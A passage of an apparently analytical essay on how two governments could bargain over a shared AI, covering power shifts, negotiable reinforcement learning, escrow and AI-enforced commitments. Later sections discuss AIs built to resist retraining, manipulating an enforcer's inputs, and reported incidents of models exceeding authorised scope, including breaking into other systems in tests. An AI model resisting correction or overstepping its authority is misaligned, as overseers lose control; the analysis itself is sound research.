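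Chadefaux accepts that some capabilities, such as morale, training and experience, are not transferable. He thinks this matters less than it seems because they mostly work in combination with material ones. He suggests treating power as M^a × I^(1−a), where M is material capabilities, I is immaterial capabilities, and a is the weight on M. A cut in M can then offset any increase in I.

This formula matters for know-how, which the previous section described as the hardest part of control to bargain over. If know-how and chips counted equally in the formula and A's know-how doubled, A could restore the old odds by giving up half of its chips. B could compensate A with more of the shared AI's output. This offset depends on the formula multiplying know-how and chips, though. If A's engineers learned how to train a strong model with very few chips, taking chips away from A would do much less to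 restore the odds.

Large, indivisible capabilities are a more serious obstacle. The dissertation calls them hard to find, since even nuclear arsenals can be reduced gradually. The article is more cautious and gives a state's first nuclear weapon as an example. If A must either keep such a capability or give it up entirely, keeping it may not satisfy B, while giving it up may make A the side that fears being weaker later. A private copy of the model poses the same problem. Chadefaux adds that problems with third parties and domestic politics can outweigh the benefits of a trade, but he cites several treaties and troop withdrawals as evidence that states do bargain over their own power.

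### When a benefit is also a source of leverage

The proof needs benefits that leave the odds unchanged. Chadefaux concedes in his dissertation that there may be none, and instead places benefits on a continuum according to how much they change the odds. Weapons and forts are near one end, religious and symbolic monuments are near the other, and money and natural resources are in between. Even Paris taxis had a military use in 1914, when the French army requisitioned them to carry troops to the Battle of the Marne.

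Giving A more of the shared AI's work need not ruin the trade if each extra unit adds only a little to A's leverage. In the earlier dispute, A has half of the benefits and a 0.65 chance, with δ = 0.9 and a breakdown cost of 1. If extra benefits don't affect the odds, B will raise A's share to 0.75 at once. If each extra tenth of the benefits also raises A's chance by about 1.7 percentage points, B will raise A's share only to 0.6 at first, and the share will then rise gradually to 0.8 over the following periods. B ends up somewhat worse off, but there is no breakdown.

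If each extra tenth raised A's chance by ten percentage points, B would concede only 0.025 in the first period. A and B would then be back in Fearon's original game, where what they divide also determines their strength. A would still gain, but slowly, and the delay would harm the bargain unless A was willing to wait.

### When the rising side won't wait

Fearon assumed that both sides have the same discount factor. Chadefaux drops that assumption and finds that war can still occur even though p is continuous. This can happen when the rising side is less patient than the declining one and p is steep, meaning that a small gain in benefits brings a large gain in leverage.

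In the dissertation's example, A starts with a quarter of the benefits. Its chance of prevailing is the square root of the share it held last period, so it begins with even odds. Each side loses 0.1 if bargaining breaks down. A cares only about the present (δ_A = 0), and B values both periods equally (δ_B = 1).

A could get 0.4 by breaking off, so it won't accept less than 0.4 now. But if A takes 0.4, its chance next period rises to about 0.63. B would get 0.6 now and about 0.27 later, or 0.87 in total, while breaking off is worth 0.9. The bargain fails because B does better by breaking off than by giving A the smallest share A will accept.

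When A and B are equally patient, A values B's later concessions as much as B values what it gives up. A can therefore capture everything saved by avoiding a fight, and it always prefers gradual gains to fighting. If A is less patient than B, it values those later gains less than B values what it would lose. When the difference exceeds what a breakdown would destroy, no division satisfies both. If benefits and leverage were separate, B could compensate an impatient A immediately with benefits alone, so Chadefaux's peaceful result would hold even with unequal patience.

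How impatient A must be for the deal to fail depends on the shape of p and on the costs of a breakdown. In the square-root example, the deal would hold even if A valued the second period at only a tenth of the first. If p instead rises almost vertically once A's share passes a quarter, B can give A hardly anything extra today, and nearly all of A's reward comes later. The deal then fails if A values the second period at less than about 43% of the first. That threshold rises to about 92% if a breakdown costs each side only 0.01. (These thresholds come from applying Chadefaux's condition to other numbers.) A modest difference in patience could therefore make the deal fail if both governments think the AI is worth far more than a breakdown would cost them.

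Chadefaux's dissertation says that frequent renegotiation would prevent war in the fused case, but supports this only with a diagram. The claim looks doubtful for a long partnership. Suppose A and B renegotiate every month, with monthly discount factors of 0.98 for A and 0.99 for B. A again starts with a quarter of the benefits and even odds, p is again almost vertical, and breaking off would lose each side 2% of what the whole stream is worth to it. B lets A's odds rise so slowly that A has to wait about eight and a half years, with little more than a quarter of the benefits, before it can take the rest. Waiting is worth about 17 to A and breaking off now is worth 24, so A would break off. Meeting weekly wouldn't help, because how fast A's odds rise depends on how patient B is.

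Chadefaux cautions that discount rates are hard to observe, so it's difficult to tell in advance which governments are impatient. He suggests that autocrats may be more patient than elected leaders, which would make a rising democracy and a declining autocracy the most dangerous pair. In a joint AI project, the impatient principal might be a firm that is running out of money. B could reduce the risk by paying that firm in cash or output at once, as long as the payment doesn't also strengthen the firm's hold on the AI.

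### Which goals could the AI serve without shifting leverage?

The obvious rule is to let A's extra weight in the AI's objective go to domestic welfare but not to military research. The AI might then provide more tutoring or elderly care in A, design flood defences or help preserve minority languages, but it would not design missiles. No study appears to have measured how much bargaining power each kind of work gives A, so any ranking is a guess. Tutoring and elderly care probably add little bargaining power within a few years. Drug discovery and cheaper energy add more, because they make A richer.

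For a shared AI, a better test than whether work is civilian or military is whether the output would help A if the partnership broke down. Restricting only military work would leave out some of the most important cases, such as chip design and AI research, which are civilian work in most countries but could bring A closer to running its own system without B. A better method for training AI models would help A after a breakdown, while a weapon that A could never use against B might not.

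Even a purely domestic benefit can free up money for military or technical uses. If the AI takes over part of the work in A's hospitals, A's government can spend the savings on data centres. This effect should be strongest when the AI replaces a large existing expense, and weakest when it provides something A's government wouldn't otherwise have paid for, such as tutoring that no school offered before.

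The principals could also separate the choice of problems from the ownership of the results. A's larger weight might let it decide which diseases the AI studies, while both governments receive every finding. Since leverage depends on relative strength, sharing the results should change p less than giving them to only one side. A might still be better at using the shared results, particularly if it has more laboratories and factories.

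Even when a limit is clear, compliance has to be verified. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies with both civilian and military uses to explain why states managed to limit some and not others. They found that it matters how easily an outsider can tell civilian use from military use, and how widely the technology is spread through the economy and the armed forces. Wide use matters because inspections then expose many unrelated secrets. When the uses look alike and the technology is widespread, agreements almost always fail.

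In talks on anti-satellite weapons during the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted a proposed ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that it was a civilian craft but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. Nuclear technology looked equally ambiguous, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. States nevertheless accepted inspections, partly because nuclear plants are isolated from most other activities, so inspectors would learn little else there.

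A general-purpose AI seems closer to the space case. A request to improve a drone's navigation may look the same whether the drone will deliver parcels or bombs, and the records that could show its purpose might also reveal A's plans in many other areas. Unlike the rivals that Vaynman and Volpe studied, B helps to run the system, so it may already see some of those records. B could check how much computing time goes to chip design or AI research without reading every request. It would then notice large shifts in what the AI works on, but would miss a valuable result that took only an afternoon to produce.

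## Agreements whose weights change as events prove one side right

So far A and B have agreed on every forecast. If they disagree, both may prefer a bet to any fixed division, as with the mediator's terms described at the start.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, illustrate this with a cake. A robot can split the cake evenly between its two owners or give all of it to one. Each owner values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but one is 90% sure the cake will be red and the other is 90% sure it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to the first owner when it is red and to the second when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this plan until they see the cake, when the owner who was wrong about the colour gets nothing.

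The robot can carry out this plan only if the weights it puts on the owners' interests depend on what it sees. With a fixed weight between one-third and two-thirds, it always cuts the cake, and with a fixed weight outside that range, it always gives the same owner the whole cake.

### The theorem

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves the general result. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for the other. Each principal has its own goals and its own model of the world, which gives a probability for everything the AI might observe after any series of actions. At every step, a Pareto-optimal AI chooses the action that maximises

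w_A × P_A(observations so far) × E_A[U_A] + w_B × P_B(observations so far) × E_B[U_B]

The starting weights w_A and w_B are fixed when the principals sign. P_A is the probability A's model assigned to the AI's observations, given the AI's actions. E_A[U_A] is A's expected utility from here on, according to A's model. The AI therefore judges A's interests by A's forecasts and B's interests by B's, and each side's weight grows or shrinks with the accuracy of its forecasts. If the two models are identical, the probabilities cancel and the weights never change, as in an older result by the economist John Harsanyi.

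In the proof, the AI can choose at random between policies. This makes the set of achievable outcomes convex, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the utilities the two principals expect at the start. Critch then treats the weights as the odds of an imaginary coin toss, which decides whether the world follows A's model and only A's goals count, or follows B's model and only B's goals count. An AI that acts well in this imaginary world updates its odds on the coin by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives, and those odds are the new weights. So if A's forecasts prove better, the AI gives A's goals more weight, even though nobody has learned that those goals are better.

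The result requires each principal to know the other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. Critch calls this unrealistic when one side has seen things the other hasn't. In that case, one principal might offer the other some weight in exchange for the other's information.

### Two events that A expected

Suppose A and B start with equal weights. A gives the first drug the AI designs a 0.8 probability of passing its trials, and B gives it 0.2. If the drug passes, A's weight becomes proportional to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so after rescaling they are 0.8 and 0.2. If each gives a second drug the same probability as the first, the weights become about 0.94 and 0.06 if it passes, and return to 0.5 each if it fails.

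If each side's utility is logarithmic in its benefits, as in the earlier budget example, its share equals its weight. At signing, A and B each value the bet on the first drug as much as a guaranteed 0.61 of the benefits, so their valuations add up to 1.21 times the total benefits.

That optimism can make a joint project possible. If each government thought it could get 0.55 by building its own AI, no fixed division would satisfy both, but this bet would. Critch and Russell hope that such terms will make sharing an AI more attractive than racing to build separate ones.

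### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule on a robot that crosses a small icy grid to reach one of two goals. The first principal wanted goal 1 and believed the robot's moves always succeed. The second wanted goal 2 and believed the ice makes one move in five fail.

In the first run, the moves always succeeded. The robot set off for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. Each success multiplied the first principal's odds by 1/0.8, which raised them about sixfold over the eight moves. In the second run, the ice was slippery and the first move failed. The first principal had given failure no chance, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover. A government that states complete certainty and is wrong once would lose all its influence in the same way.

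Desai and colleagues also asked when the losing principal would notice that it was losing, since it might then be tempted to stop cooperating. They simulated 100 runs from each position, using the losing side's own model. In the first run, the second principal expected the robot to reach goal 2 until the robot turned, when its expected reward fell sharply. In the second run, the first principal's prospects collapsed after a single move. Neither principal could actually quit, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but gives no evidence about what a disappointed government would do.

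The NIPS 2018 conference accepted the paper and published its reviews. One reviewer doubted that people would agree to a Pareto-optimal plan that treats them unfairly, and thought many would choose a fairer plan even if it was worse overall. Another pointed out that the test had very few states.

### When the losing side wants to leave

In the data centre example, both governments knew that A would grow stronger, and B broke off at the start. Here each side expects to gain, so both sign, and the trouble comes after the first drug passes.

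Suppose A and B would each prevail in a breakdown with probability 0.5, and a breakdown would cost each of them a tenth of the AI's total value. B's weight is now 0.2. If it stays there, B gets 0.2 for ever, while a breakdown is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so B is dissatisfied. Its weight has moved and its leverage has not. (This compares averages, which suits a side that is indifferent to risk. A side with logarithmic benefits would dread a fight it might lose completely, but it would still leave if a breakdown split the project and left it with a certain 0.4.)

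Much milder disagreements have the same effect. If A had given the event a probability of 0.6 and B had given it 0.4, one such event would lower B's weight to 0.4, where B is indifferent between staying and leaving. A second would lower it to 0.31.

Critch notes that his theorem ignores what each side could get without an agreement. A policy that serves only one principal is also Pareto optimal, but the other principal would never agree to it. He suggests choosing a policy that gives both sides more than their best alternative. But a policy that does this at signing can stop doing so a year later. Critch and Russell say that bets of this kind could help negotiations succeed "provided the principals remained willing to uphold the contract" once the bets are settled. They leave to future work the case where principals keep some control over the AI after it exists, as A and B do.

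B's dissatisfaction doesn't have to end in a breakdown. A would rather give back weight until B holds 0.4, keeping 0.6 for itself, than get 0.4 from a breakdown. But B then never bears its full loss, and A can foresee this when it signs. B's promise to accept a weight of 0.2 is therefore not credible, for the same reason A's promise of restraint was not credible in Fearon's examples. A breakdown becomes likely if A refuses to reopen the terms because it thinks it won fairly, or if the AI is hard to retrain.

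Whether B stays also depends on what it has learned from the event. Suppose a similar bet comes up every period and B still gives each event a probability of 0.2. B then sees the first result as bad luck and expects its weight to recover. With δ = 0.9, it expects to average about three-quarters of the benefits over time, so it stays. But if the event has persuaded B that A was right all along, B expects its weight to keep falling and has a strong reason to leave, so evidence that settles the disagreement can end the partnership.

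### Would they state their forecasts honestly?

One NIPS reviewer liked that each principal benefits from supplying a model that predicts well, and thought this removed the incentive to cheat. Critch is less confident and lists misreported beliefs among the unsolved problems.

The drug example supports Critch. If B states 0.2 and A truly believes 0.8, A does best by stating 0.6. It then holds 0.75 if the drug passes and 0.33 if it fails, instead of 0.8 and 0.2. On its real forecast, A values this as much as a certain 0.64, up from 0.61. If both sides shade their forecasts in this way, they end up stating two-thirds and one-third, and each values the bet at only 0.58. Both would have preferred honesty, but neither can rely on the other for it. (These figures assume logarithmic benefits.)

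The weights also depend on what the AI observes, which a government that runs the data centre may be able to influence. If A could feed the system false trial results, it could win bets on those trials, so B would need its own access to the records that settle each bet.

### Capping the bet

A and B could agree that neither side's weight will fall below what it could get if the agreement broke down, which here means keeping both weights between 0.4 and 0.6. Neither side then has a reason to leave after losing the bet on the first drug. At signing, each side values the capped bet as much as a guaranteed 0.55 of the benefits, so it keeps about half of the gain that the full bet seemed to offer.

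Beker and Espino (2015), in *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns under Limited Enforceability*, study the same kind of limit in a model of financial markets. Under fairly mild conditions, if traders with different beliefs can bet freely and must always honour their bets, those with wrong beliefs eventually lose everything. Beker and Espino instead allow only arrangements in which nobody would ever do better by quitting and living on their own income. Shares still move as events favour one side or the other, but a trader who is permanently too pessimistic always keeps something.

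The model was built to explain stock returns. A government that leaves a shared AI has no guaranteed income to fall back on, so its leverage takes the place of that income. Leverage can also change for other reasons. If A finishes a new data centre, for example, the cap has to move too.

The cap is the bargaining range, so it also leaves the weights the least room to move where the stakes are highest. With breakdown costs of a hundredth each, the weights could move only between 0.49 and 0.51, and the bet would be nearly worthless.

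### Moving control along with the weights

The other remedy is to shift leverage by as much as the weights. B would accept a weight of 0.2 if its chance of prevailing fell to 0.3, because a breakdown would then also be worth 0.2 to B. The agreement could require B to give A enough control rights, if the first drug passes, to raise A's chance of prevailing from 0.5 to 0.7.

But B still holds those rights when the result arrives, and handing them over would halve what it could get from a breakdown, so it would do better to refuse and demand new terms. This is the same jump problem, except that the drug trial determines when it occurs. The transfer could work if B could not refuse it, for instance because a neutral party already held the keys or because the AI itself carried out the contract.

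Control is easier to keep in line with the weights when the bets are small. If A gives an event a probability of 0.51 and B gives it 0.49, A's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.51 if the event happens. When leverage follows influence one for one, B would just accept a slice of exactly that size in Fearon's game. Control could then follow the weights in many small steps, so long as the rights involved can be divided that finely. B could also regain influence, since events decide which way the weights move. But if A's forecasts are consistently better, B still loses its say over the AI.

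### Should the principals bet at all?

Some economists object to such bets even when everyone pays. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) describes a town where everyone wants to renovate the shopping street. Half the residents want this because they expect it to bring crowds of tourists, and the other half because they expect it won't. Everyone knows that one half will be disappointed. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*.

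Blume and colleagues prove that when beliefs differ, a plan that is Pareto optimal by the parties' own forecasts can't be Pareto optimal for any single true set of probabilities. In the drug example, their test shows that an equal split would be better for both A and B if the true chance of success were between about 0.34 and 0.66. If it were one half, the bet would be worth as much to each side as getting 0.4 for certain, though both think it is worth 0.61. Blume and colleagues concede that nobody knows the true probabilities and that no rule is best for all of them. They argue for restrictions that help over a wide range of possible probabilities.

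An AI that used one compromise forecast for both principals would turn down plans that both of them want, such as the bet on the cake. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) finds that even a planner who treats people's beliefs flexibly has difficulty respecting every unanimous preference without ignoring somebody.

Principals can also bet without meaning to. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a group choosing a voting rule for an amendment. Supporters and opponents each believe that more than two-thirds of the voters agree with them, so everyone is happy to require a two-thirds majority. The founders of a joint AI project could adopt a two-thirds rule for the same reason, and the first contested vote would then settle a bet over control rights that none of them had quantified. Asking each founder beforehand how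 it expects the first few votes to go would reveal such a bet while they all still had an equal reason to renegotiate.

Nobody appears to have extended negotiable reinforcement learning in 2025 or 2026 to principals who can leave the agreement. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes newer work on AI for people with conflicting values. Some of this work combines their preferences through voting, welfare or bargaining formulas. Other work examines how to get people to report their preferences truthfully, or how parties try to gain influence over the result.

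## Letting the AI itself enforce the bargain

If the AI could transfer control rights by itself, a government that had lost a bet could not refuse to hand them over. This ability might also solve the broader problem that makes bargains fail in Fearon's and Powell's models, which is that nobody can bind a party's later choices. Because A and B are dividing the shared AI's own work, the AI might keep to the division they first agreed on, even if either of them later wanted to change it.

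States without a court usually rely on retaliation to enforce agreements. Fearon (1998) points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that this works poorly here, because a deal that shifts bargaining power also weakens the side that would have to retaliate.

In the data centre example, A's chance of prevailing rises from 0.6 to 0.8. B breaks off, although both governments would do better with a permanent division that gives A 0.65 of the benefits. B would sign if the AI could hold them both to that division. Dividing the benefits would not be enough, because once A is stronger, a breakdown is worth 7 to it and the agreed share only 6.5, so A would seize the system. To deter this, there must also be some chance that the AI would stop working for a government that seized it. As with B's shutdown switch, a small chance is enough, here one in 16.

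### What a commitment device does

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), an early research agenda, defines a *commitment device* as something that compels a party to keep a commitment. A device can change the party's incentives, as a fine does, or remove some of its options, as when an invading army burns its boats.

Commitments are most powerful when they are conditional. The agenda's example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as the standoff between Fearon's gunslingers. If one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the dilemma disappears because the other player can no longer gain by cheating. People find such commitments hard to make alone, probably because the conditions get complicated, so they mostly use contracts that need everybody's consent. According to the 2020 agenda, capable algorithms, cryptography and trusted hardware should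 let people delegate conditional commitments to machines without a central authority.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could act on complex conditions and so help with contracts that don't foresee every case. A and B's contract couldn't list in advance every piece of research that would strengthen A against B, but an AI might judge each request as it came in.

### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

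Patell and Guest study a harder version of the problem, in which the United States tries to convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two obstacles that also apply to partners.

They call one the *power shift problem*. A promise has to hold in a future where the country that made it is far stronger, and penalties that look large today may look trivial then. The other is the *type shift problem*. A government that means its promise today may later have different leaders, or the same leaders with new ambitions. In their model, a rival refrains from a preventive attack only if the chance of such a change is at most c/V_B, where c is what the rival would lose by attacking and V_B is what it would lose if the stronger state turned on it.

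Suppose that A intends to keep the 0.65 division. The agreement is then worth 3.5 to B and breaking off is worth 3, so c is 0.5. If a later government in A took all it could, B would be left with 1, so V_B is 2.5. B stays only if it puts the chance of such a government at 0.2 or less. If B thought an election had a one in four chance of producing one, that would end the project, even though both sides trust each other today.

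### Signals and deposits

Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal a state might use to make its promise credible. *Tying hands* means accepting a penalty, such as public disgrace, that applies only if the state breaks its word. In their model, this restrains an aggressive government only if the penalty is at least as large as its gain from domination. They doubt that disgrace is large enough, because American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country would care less about what other countries thought.

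A state can also incur *sunk costs* now or *installment costs* later, whatever it goes on to do. Neither changes what it would gain by breaking its promise. They also don't reveal its intentions, because an aggressive state has even more reason than a restrained one to accept costs for peace until it is strong enough to attack. They would not help A and B, who already know each other's aims.

*Reducible costs* are more useful, because the state incurs them in advance and recovers them only by keeping its word. Patell and Guest's main example is *escrow*, in which a third party holds something valuable that the state forfeits if it breaks the commitment.

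How large a deposit A needs depends on what else protects B. If the AI keeps to the 0.65 division unless both governments agree to change it, A can get more only through a breakdown, which would raise its payoff from 6.5 to 7. A deposit of 0.5, a twentieth of the AI's total value, is enough to offset that gain. If A can instead demand a new division and leave B to accept or break off, it can raise its payoff to 9, so the deposit has to be 2.5, a quarter of the total.

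Escrow has its own problems. If the third party returns the deposit on a fixed date, A can wait until then and break the agreement. Patell and Guest's proposal to keep chips abroad and use them remotely avoids this, because the deposit never has to be returned. A cash deposit may also deter a breach less if AI makes the depositor much richer. Patell and Guest suggest raising the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A strong enough A might also take the deposit back by force. The holder could reduce that risk by destroying the deposit at the first sign of a breach, so that A would have to strike the holder and B at once.

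Escrow looks more practical between partners than between rivals. Partners already need a place to put their chips, and that computing power should become more valuable as the AI does.

### Making a breach impossible

Patell and Guest use the term *foreclosure guarantee* for an action that makes later abuse extremely difficult or impossible. For example, an AI could lack the abilities that would let a state dominate others, or have them but refuse to use them even when its operator asked.

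The mildest option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into a *model specification*, a developer's document describing how it intends an AI to behave. They regard this as a useful signal even if officials could get around it, and they would add audits and a public procedure for changing the document. Partners such as A and B could go further than rivals by writing their objective weights, and the rules for changing them, into one specification. Both could monitor the training meant to make the AI follow it, though that training can fail.

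The chips that run an AI could also enforce limits on it. Some researchers have proposed using *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, which are mechanisms on those chips, to keep an AI from having particular abilities. Patell and Guest report that the technology might still need several years. A shared project could use a simpler mechanism that blocks any version of the AI that A and B have not both approved. The chips would not need to assess what the version can do.

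Patell and Guest also propose changes to institutions, such as appointing officials with a record of restraint, limiting secrecy around AI-derived weapons, and giving Congress more say over first strikes. The equivalent for A would be a law requiring its legislature to approve any withdrawal from the project. This could help against a slow change of policy but would do little against a sudden seizure. Patell and Guest note a similar weakness in a 2014 bill that covered combat lasting more than a week, since a strike with AI-derived weapons could be over sooner.

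*Active shields*, an idea from Eric Drexler's 1980s writing on nanotechnology, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. To reassure rivals, they would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, and neither the operator nor the enemy could be able to fool them about whether an attack had happened. Each side would also push for criteria that it secretly knew how to fake. Patell and Guest think simple limits on location would be easier to agree on, because a weapon would only have to detect its own position. The same distinction should matter for a shared AI. Enforcing "run only on the machines in this building" doesn't require judging thousands of ambiguous requests, as enforcing "never help A against B" would.

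*Automatic degradation* reverses the mechanism by locking or destroying the operator's own assets if the operator breaks its commitment. Patell and Guest compare it to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a participant reported serious violations, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The danger is a false alarm, whether accidental or faked by an adversary. Locking the assets for a fixed period would do less damage than destroying them but would also deter less.

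Automatic degradation probably gains more than the other measures from the move to a shared AI. Between rivals, the trigger is a first strike somewhere in the world, which sensors have to recognise and an enemy might fake, whereas partners can use an event inside a system they both monitor, such as a training run B hasn't approved. A lock would also help keep A in the agreement by creating a small chance of failure after a seizure. B has less reason than a rival to fake a violation, because the lock also stops B's benefits, but B might still do it if it was about to leave anyway.

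### Who can change the enforcer?

All of this assumes the enforcer stays as A and B built it. Game theorists have met this difficulty in a simpler setting, Moshe Tennenholtz's *program equilibrium* (2004), where players commit themselves by submitting computer programs that can read each other's code before acting. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that such schemes run into trouble when nobody can inspect the code fully or somebody can change it after inspection. A large AI model has both weaknesses, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules and that a short training run can change.

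A may be able to gain an advantage without changing the program. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) describes two cars that inspect each other's programs at a crossing and then act on a shared signal. An owner can do better by altering a car to misread the signal in its own favour, and inspecting the program may not reveal the change. The paper concludes that the players also need some commitment to the game itself. For A and B, this means protecting the AI's sources of information as well as the AI, as the risk of false trial results suggested.

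B should break off at the start if it thinks there is more than about a 0.2 chance that A can secretly get control of the enforcer. The threshold is the same for the risk of a change of government in A.

One response is to build an AI that resists retraining, which strengthens the commitment but leaves the partners unable to correct mistakes. Patell and Guest point out that researchers often treat the ability to change an AI's goals as a requirement for preventing accidents. A better design would accept only changes that both governments approve, perhaps using split keys. Enforcement would then come largely from the keys and the people who guard them, with the AI adding judgement and constant monitoring. Joint approval also makes errors harder to fix, because if the AI turned out to misread the contract in A's favour, A could refuse to approve the repair.

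A and B could give the job to a neutral company, but it would have interests too. *Conditional Recall* cites work by Akbarpour and Li showing that many standard auctions become unworkable if a rational auctioneer can exploit what it learns from the bidders. A company that trained the enforcer and saw every request from two governments would have much more to exploit than an auctioneer does.

A guarantee that covers only the present AI system may not last long, because AI systems already help to build their successors. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each system would help to build another only if the successor carried the same guarantee. They think this would be extremely hard to achieve, and warn that the same technique could lock in badly chosen or malicious principles. A could also train a separate AI outside the project. They suggest that the degradation trigger might cover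 such attempts, but this would again depend on detecting them.

### Can each side check what the AI is serving?

Patell and Guest divide verification into two claims. The first is that the AI systems a rival knows about will not help to dominate it, and the second is that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. As a partner, B is much better placed than a rival to check the first claim, because it can have staff in the building, keep its own copy of the training records and test the same model that A uses. B is hardly better placed to check the second, since being part of the joint project doesn't let it see what A runs elsewhere.

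Even with full access to the shared AI, testers can only check how it behaves in the cases they think of, while the contract matters most in a crisis that nobody has rehearsed. Recent experience isn't reassuring. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that some of their models had acted outside the limits the companies set, including by breaking into other organisations' systems during tests. In September, the press reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

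These incidents don't show that an enforcer would favour one partner over another. But most of an enforcer's job is staying within its authority, and the companies had strong reasons to make sure their systems did. A and B could reasonably use current AI systems to monitor an agreement and raise alarms, with people deciding what to do next. Giving an AI system sole power to interpret and enforce the agreement would be premature.

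### The risks of being able to bind oneself

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that a device that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. Ransomware gangs, for example, would make more money if they could guarantee to restore victims' files after payment.

Suppose that before any shift in power, A will accept any share above 0.5 and B any share above 0.3. Each can program its own negotiating system to break off talks unless it gets the share it demands. If A does this first, demanding 0.69, B does best to accept the remaining 0.31. B has the same reason to go first and demand 0.49. If they both commit at the same time, their demands add up to 1.18, more than the total of 1, and the talks fail even though many divisions would have suited both. This contest to commit first is a *commitment race*.

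An automated commitment could also be carried out by mistake. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch even if an attack had incapacitated its leaders. In 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system. People who can intervene reduce such risks, but a commitment may be credible only to the extent that they can't. A and B might compromise on an override that requires both governments' consent. It would stop most accidents, but not one that either government wanted to continue.

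### Why an enforceable deal may be harder to reach

Fearon's 1998 article identifies a less obvious drawback of successful enforcement. Fearon accepts political scientists' earlier argument that a long future helps states to cooperate by making agreements easier to enforce, since each state has more to lose if the other stops cooperating. But states have to choose a deal before they can enforce it, and a long future also gives each of them more reason to hold out for the deal it prefers.

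His model has two stages. At first, two states disagree over two possible deals, and each pays a cost for every year without agreement until one of them gives in. Then they carry out the deal, and either can cheat for a time Δ before the other notices. The deal holds if, for each state,

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + k)/(a − z)]

Here r is the yearly rate at which the states discount the future, so a patient state has an r near 0. A state gets z per year under the deal and a per year while cheating undetected, and it bears a yearly cost of k if cooperation collapses. The total yearly benefit is 1, and a is greater than 1. With r = 0.1, a = 1.2 and k = 0.1, a state that gets only 0.35 per year will keep the deal if the other state would catch it cheating within about four years. With r = 0.01, it will keep the deal if it would be caught within 42 years.

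An AI that noticed every breach at once would reduce Δ to almost nothing, so practically any division would be enforceable. But this would also give A and B more to bargain over. Fearon notes that if only one deal is enforceable, the states have nothing to bargain over, and they settle on it.

Suppose that A wants 0.65 and B wants to give it only 0.55. Unless one gives in immediately, Fearon's model puts the average delay at

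(x − y)/(r[1 + k_A + k_B − (x − y)])

where x and y are A's shares under the two deals. If each side loses 0.1 for every year without agreement, the average delay is about 11 months when r = 0.1 and about nine years when r = 0.01. Patient governments wait longer because the better deal is worth more to them and the waiting costs them less.

The result depends heavily on having only two deals to choose from. Fearon admits that if the states know each other's positions and can offer any compromise, most models predict immediate agreement. Long delays can return when each state is unsure how little the other would accept, since holding out is then a way to show strength. So A and B in the data centre example, who are fully informed, would not find it hard to agree on a permanent division, but real governments might well.

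Fearon's evidence is suggestive, but he says he has no systematic test. Border disputes can last for decades, while central banks often agree quickly on short joint interventions. He also reads the early Cold War arms race as a contest of endurance. In 1955, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return.

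He adds that states don't bargain seriously over deals they expect nobody to enforce. If two governments settled the goals of a shared AI in a few weeks, one explanation would be that neither expected anyone to enforce the terms.

### Permanent or renewable terms

A shorter agreement lowers the stakes. If δ = 0.99, a period is a year, and the AI's yearly output is worth 1, the disputed tenth of the benefits is worth about 10 under a permanent deal and about 0.5 under a five-year deal. Fearon finds that states settle sooner, on average, when the gains from cooperating are shorter-lived.

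Temporary terms can also attract hesitant partners. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began under interim agreements. According to *How to make the future better*, their temporary status helped bring in countries other than the United States. Negotiations on permanent agreements started five years later, and the permanent agreements took effect four years after that.

There is also a case against making the bargain permanent. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that AGI-enforced institutions are fairly likely within our lifetimes and would have extremely persistent effects. A and B might decide in one negotiation what their descendants can ask of the AI, with no way to change it later. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends research on systems that can renegotiate their commitments fairly when circumstances change.

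But the shift in power becomes a problem again each time an agreement comes up for renewal. Suppose that in the data centre example the AI reliably enforces an equal split for a fixed term. When the term ends, A has a 0.8 chance of prevailing and takes 0.9 of the stream from then on. B signs only if the term lasts at least seven years. With δ = 0.99 and each side still losing a tenth of the stream in a breakdown, the minimum is 69 years. Even if B got every benefit during the term, it would need about 25 years. (These figures extend Fearon's 1995 model and are not his.) So the patient governments that would fight longest over a permanent deal also can't rely on a short one.

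They could avoid this by letting the objective weights, which divide the benefits, expire every few years while keeping fixed the rules on control, such as who may retrain, copy or shut down the AI. If A's chance at the end of the term were still 0.6, A could demand no more than 0.7, leaving B the 0.3 it can get by breaking off today. B could then accept a term of any length, as long as it got at least 0.3 during it. A would also have to offset the strength it gained from its own data centre, for example with the kind of transfer that Chadefaux describes.

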